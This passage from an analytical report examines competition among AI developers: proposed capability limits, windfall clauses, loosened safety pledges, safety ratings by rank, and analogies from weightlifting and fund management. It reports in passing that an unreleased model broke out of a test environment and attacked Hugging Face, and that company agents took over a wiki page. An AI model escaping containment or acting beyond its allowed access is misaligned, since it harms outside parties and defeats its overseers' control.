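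Amodei went further in his September essay and called for companies to coordinate on a slower pace. Anthropic has so far committed itself mainly to openness. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give evaluators from several organisations access like that of the company's own risk assessors. This binds Anthropic before anyone else, but the company gives up much less than it would by slowing down alone.

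OpenAI's proposal would bind the leader first. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

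Such a limit would not affect a laggard until it had caught up. The leader would wait at a safety threshold while the laggard closed the gap, as in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm pacing strategy. Unlike pacing, a limit also rewards meeting the safety requirement, because the first company to do so could be the first to move on. Companies would then compete partly on safety research, though each would also be tempted to claim too early that it had met the requirement.

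The choice of measure could undo much of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't capture this second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

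Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A leader held at the limit would still advance at half speed, so a laggard six months behind would need about a year to catch up, instead of the six months it would need if the leader stopped.

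Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

| Arrangement | Who has to act first | What a careless outsider changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's clause for strong competitors | Nobody until every relevant competitor is safe | Cancels the duty |
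| White House Accord | All six signatories | Nothing in the text, but the danger remains |
| Agreed capability limits | The leader | Nothing until it nears the limit, then it can overtake |
| Common rule on research | Every developer at once | It gains ground from the first day |

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause commits whoever wins to give away part of its profits, which lowers effective enmity. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. This condition also depends on all competitors, but it makes joining safer, because a company that signs early loses nothing if others refuse.

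Each additional competitor makes a matching clause harder to satisfy, but in the windfall-clause model, companies gain more from the clause as their number grows. With two companies that don't yet know who is ahead, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, each would rather promise away its whole windfall than race if it values a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five companies, the threshold falls to 33 cents because the race without a clause is much more dangerous.

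Once companies know their positions, a leader with a narrow lead usually still wants to sign. If Alder and Birch value a donated dollar at 80 cents, a promise to give away 79% of the prize lets Alder take complete precautions. Alder's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84 and Birch's from 0.05 to 0.67. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without an agreement would only lose by signing.

The promise can help even if laggards don't sign, because Birch cares about what happens when it loses, and that depends on Alder's promise. If Alder alone promised the same 79%, Birch's effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.33, and Alder could raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.61. The same promise would reassure Cedar and every other laggard. An outsider can't cancel the promise by being careless, but the promise may not reassure it. If the outsider values the donations no more than it values Alder's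 success, its enmity stays at 0.8. A foreign government might well see an American company's gifts that way.

Gan's model also supports sharing the prize. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's expected value to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger drop than removing one of the three developers would produce. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats prize sharing as a complement to liability, because sharing weakens the need to deploy first. The paper predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race as long as the winner still took everything.

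### Whether limits protect incumbents

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that will preserve their lead. The AI Daily Brief listed regulatory capture among the objections to the July statement, along with the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop on their own.

In these models, a company that stops alone loses a good deal and achieves much less than a common rule would, which answers the second complaint. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in UChicago News that firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety" to keep up with rivals. A company can therefore ask for rules that serve its own interests without trying to exclude anyone.

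The suspicion about incumbents is harder to dismiss, though its strength depends on the rule. A capability limit holds back the leader first and lets laggards catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. A common rule on research favours incumbents more, because if everyone slows equally, the leader stays ahead. Audits and safety requirements may also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Some researchers also recommend having fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

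Competition law is meant to prohibit agreements that go too far in this direction. Gan distinguishes common standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. He notes that even the Accord may raise concerns, because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. An agreement would be easier to defend if any developer could join on the same terms and its limits applied to the strongest models first.

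## How leading and trailing developers have behaved

In the race models, a developer some way behind the leader gains most from skimping on safety, and a leader acts more cautiously when its lead is large enough to allow it. The record since 2025 only partly fits this. The companies with the most capable models get the best independent safety ratings, but leading companies have loosened their published promises, and some trailing developers have become more careful.

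### What counts as skimping

A developer can skimp in at least four ways, and outsiders can see some of them better than others:

- It can shorten its testing. Companies rarely publish how long they tested a model, so this is hard to compare.
- It can release a model without a safety report. Anyone can check this, though a missing report doesn't prove that the tests never happened.
- It can use weaker safeguards than a rival whose model is equally capable. This is the closest match to the safety level in the race models, but someone has to run the same tests on both companies' models.
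- It can loosen its policy.

Most ratings compare companies on the same date, which makes laggards look somewhat worse than they should. Suppose a leader adds protection against biological misuse in January because its model has become dangerous, and a laggard six months behind adds none. The laggard is skimping only if it still has no protection in July, when its own model becomes dangerous.

Counting loosened policies has the opposite bias, because only companies that have policies can loosen them. In mid-2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had not published safety frameworks of their own, so they had few promises to weaken.

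### OpenAI's match-down clause of April 2025

OpenAI announced its match-down clause on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the clause among changes that OpenAI presented as improvements, such as clearer danger thresholds and a new kind of report on safeguards. The announcement listed the conditions for using the clause but didn't explain why OpenAI wanted it.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, as saying that "what really governs their decisions is competitive pressure". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

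Other parts of the update gave these critics some support. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use), although he was glad overall to see the framework updated. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

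OpenAI was at or near the front of a close race when it published the framework, which contains the industry's most explicit match-down clause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped several public leaderboards in March, and OpenAI released its own strong reasoning model, o3, the day after the framework. A company with rivals this close can expect them to reach the same danger thresholds soon, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

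### Anthropic's pause promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception into a match-down clause, and the third removed both the promise and the exception.

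Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take over. It also said the old policy gave it a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to adopt very expensive measures or stop. The company kept all its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's alternatives had drawbacks. It could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception. The exception would have required it to argue that its own models added little risk, and it would have been tempted to say so even if that was false.

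Williams and Freund also argue that the public lost a source of warning, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting that risk is too high and then carries on. A pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was real, and might have pushed governments to act. The new policy also raised the threshold for automated AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new policy doesn't require this at that level.

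Many people had believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. This may be the most lasting damage, because a conditional promise is mainly useful for changing what rivals expect, and rivals will expect less from a company that has already replaced a stronger promise.

Anthropic, too, was in the leading group when it made the change, but it had no decisive lead. It had made its strictest promise in September 2023, when its best model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4, and it loosened that promise after catching up. This is the opposite of what we would expect if developers were simply more reckless when behind. One likely reason is that the promise required little while dangerous capabilities were years away, and became harder to keep as the thresholds came closer.

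Other leading companies also weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta weakened its own. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing doesn't show that Anthropic caused the other changes, since OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative.

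### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a safeguard-matching clause by early December 2026. OpenAI would have had to publicly acknowledge invoking its clause, and no such announcement is known. Anthropic deleted its old exception without using it, and its delay in November 2026 was voluntary.

OpenAI may have had an opportunity to invoke its safeguard-matching clause. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards had held up in identical misuse tests, while Google's and xAI's had not. If either Google's or xAI's model had High capability in a relevant area, the result could have helped OpenAI meet the first condition of its clause. OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards the next month.

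The absence of announcements is weaker evidence that other companies haven't invoked their clauses. Google DeepMind's wording didn't require it to say publicly that it was holding back a measure because rivals had not adopted it. A company can also respond to competitors by changing its policy, as Anthropic did, without invoking its clause.

### Safety ratings by capability

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. The table adds a rough grouping of the companies by the capability of their released models.

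| Developer | Capability in mid-2026 | Safety score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading group | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Leading group | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Leading group | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Behind | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | Behind | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Behind | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
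| xAI | Behind | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | Behind | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | Behind | 0.33 | F | Not rated | No |

The three leaders average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found the same three companies clearly ahead of the rest. The gap is widest in risk assessment, where each leader got a C+, four of the others got an F, and Meta and xAI got no higher than a D+.

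Part of the gap probably reflects how much companies disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also received the five highest scores. The reviewers relied mainly on public information and could not check companies' claims, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. They also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely share that information.

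Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem, and they also find large differences. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how AI agents behave. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first for both capability and security. It also found that open-weight models were closing the gap in capability but not in security. F5 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the race models would lead us to expect the same result from developers trying to catch up.

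Rank doesn't explain everything in these tests. Google is in the leading group, yet its safeguards failed FAR.AI's tests alongside those of xAI.

### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

xAI fits the prediction best. It fell from fourth to seventh in the safety index between December 2025 and July 2026. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, but it has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The reviewers also criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. F5 placed Grok 4.5 last for security and contrasted this with its capability, so the company's weak safeguards don't simply reflect a weak model.

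Meta moved the other way, rising from sixth to fourth. In April 2026, while trying to catch up with the leaders, it published a fuller framework, with more detail about how its models could cause catastrophes and a new section on loss of control. At the same time, it weakened its earlier commitments to pause, and the reviewers found that its board has no stated power over decisions to deploy a model.

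The three Chinese companies in the index are harder to judge by the same standard. All three have signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese state research institute, but none has published its own framework. The reviewers thought the companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. They found Z.ai more open than the other two and credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. On the index's measure of current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F.

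Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the index does not cover, is a clearer counterexample. Although it was behind the leading American companies, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

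The sacrifice was fairly small. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of its improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking. But the choice of safeguard made sense for Moonshot, which later published the model's weights, making filters and monitoring of little use. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that remain after release, although someone could later train the model on that material.

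### Leaders that held back

Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models while it was ahead. The Future of Life Institute calls the original model's ability to find and exploit software flaws unprecedented. The model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public on 9 June 2026 and kept Mythos private.

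No safeguard-matching clause required Anthropic to do this. Its clauses about delay concern automated AI research, and it had removed its policy's references to cyber operations in February. The company may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of being blamed for attacks, or both.

Limiting access is also a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, which is how a leader holds back in the race models. Anthropic lost some sales, but it could keep using Mythos itself and developing its successors, so the restriction did not necessarily reduce its lead.

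OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 comes closer to that. One of its unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Separately, OpenAI could not rule out that another unreleased model, Astra, had Critical cyber capability. It paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

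Unlike Anthropic's restriction, this one followed a written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the most significant delay that a published framework is known to have caused, and it came from a requirement that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Several companies have been weakening promises of this kind.

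OpenAI also began to monitor Astra and its most capable training runs closely enough to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company with a fixed supply of computing power can therefore do about 17% less of the work it monitors this way.

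OpenAI could probably accept the delay without falling behind. Astra was released with a small lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and at the index's recent rate of progress, even a complete two-week stop would have reduced that lead by only about a quarter. But OpenAI could not have been sure in August how far ahead Astra would be, and it did not have the leading released model at the time.

When OpenAI announced the general release of Astra, it restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Customers would notice these interruptions, and a trailing developer competing for the same customers might have been less willing to risk them.

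Other evidence from the same months is less flattering to OpenAI. The company had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident. Reviewers for the safety index noted that outsiders had finished testing an OpenAI model only after the company had already used it widely internally. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

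These lapses mostly involved models inside the company, where customers and competitors could not see them. OpenAI's restraint mostly concerned models it was about to release or incidents that had become public. Independent ratings depend on public information, so they are likely to miss more of the lapses.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of rank from other differences between them. The leaders have large safety teams and many years of testing experience. Anthropic's founders made safety central to the company from the beginning, when it was still behind, so its high rating may have little to do with its present position. xAI doesn't lack money or computing power, and its poor rating may reflect its priorities more than its being behind.

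Law also affects companies unequally. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it or Mythos, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked it to. Governments have the most reason to restrict the most capable models, so a leader can look cautious when it is partly following orders. Meta may also have improved its framework because American and European deadlines were approaching.

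Capability is another explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies with stronger models reach that point first. We would learn more about the effect of rank by seeing whether trailing developers add similar safeguards when their models catch up than by comparing companies on any single date.

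The best test of how rank affects a developer's behavior would follow one company as its rank changed. As Anthropic moved from behind to the front after 2023, it weakened its promise to pause but added stronger practical safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have also exchanged the lead within months, while a company takes much longer to rebuild its safety teams and policies.

### Risk-taking by rank in other contests

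Sports and finance, unlike the AI industry, have hundreds of competitors whose rank and risk-taking researchers can measure. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies professional weightlifters. A lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts and must announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can measure how much risk the lifter chose separately from whether the lift succeeded.

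Weightlifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. Those at the top took smaller risks, as did those far behind, who had little chance of a medal. Similarly, in the one-shot race, when luck matters, the laggard is most tempted to cut its safeguards at a moderate gap. By analogy, a close challenger such as xAI or Meta would be more worrying than a distant one. But a weightlifter who fails an ambitious lift mainly hurts their own chances, whereas an AI developer can put other people at risk. Lifters also know the exact scores, while developers don't know exactly how far apart they are.

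Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, even though they had the most to gain from a successful lift. The pressure of leading may therefore cause mistakes unrelated to any decision to take risks. OpenAI's failure to monitor one of its own models might be such a mistake, though there is no way to confirm it.

Fund managers are a closer comparison in one respect, because they take risks with other people's money. Investors tend to move their savings into the year's best-performing funds, so a manager who is behind at mid-year may want to gamble. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), by Brown, Harlow and Starks, compared how much returns varied before and after the middle of the year at 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their risk more than funds that were ahead, and the difference grew over time as investors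 paid more attention to performance.

This result is less secure than the one about weightlifters. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared, apparently because the monthly returns had given a misleading measure of risk.

*Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2009) offers another explanation for the inconsistent results. Managers who were behind took more risk than those who were ahead when they had little reason to fear for their jobs, but less when dismissal was a serious threat. This suggests that a personal penalty could restrain a trailing AI developer too, but only if its managers expected the penalty even if the gamble succeeded, or feared failure more than losing the race. A chief executive whose company is running out of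 money may feel that it has little left to lose, and so fear failure less.

The AI race experiment is closer to the subject but gives weaker evidence that rank affects behavior, because players responded more to a rival's last choice than to their own position. The two policy changes fit that finding, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tied looser promises to what competitors might do.
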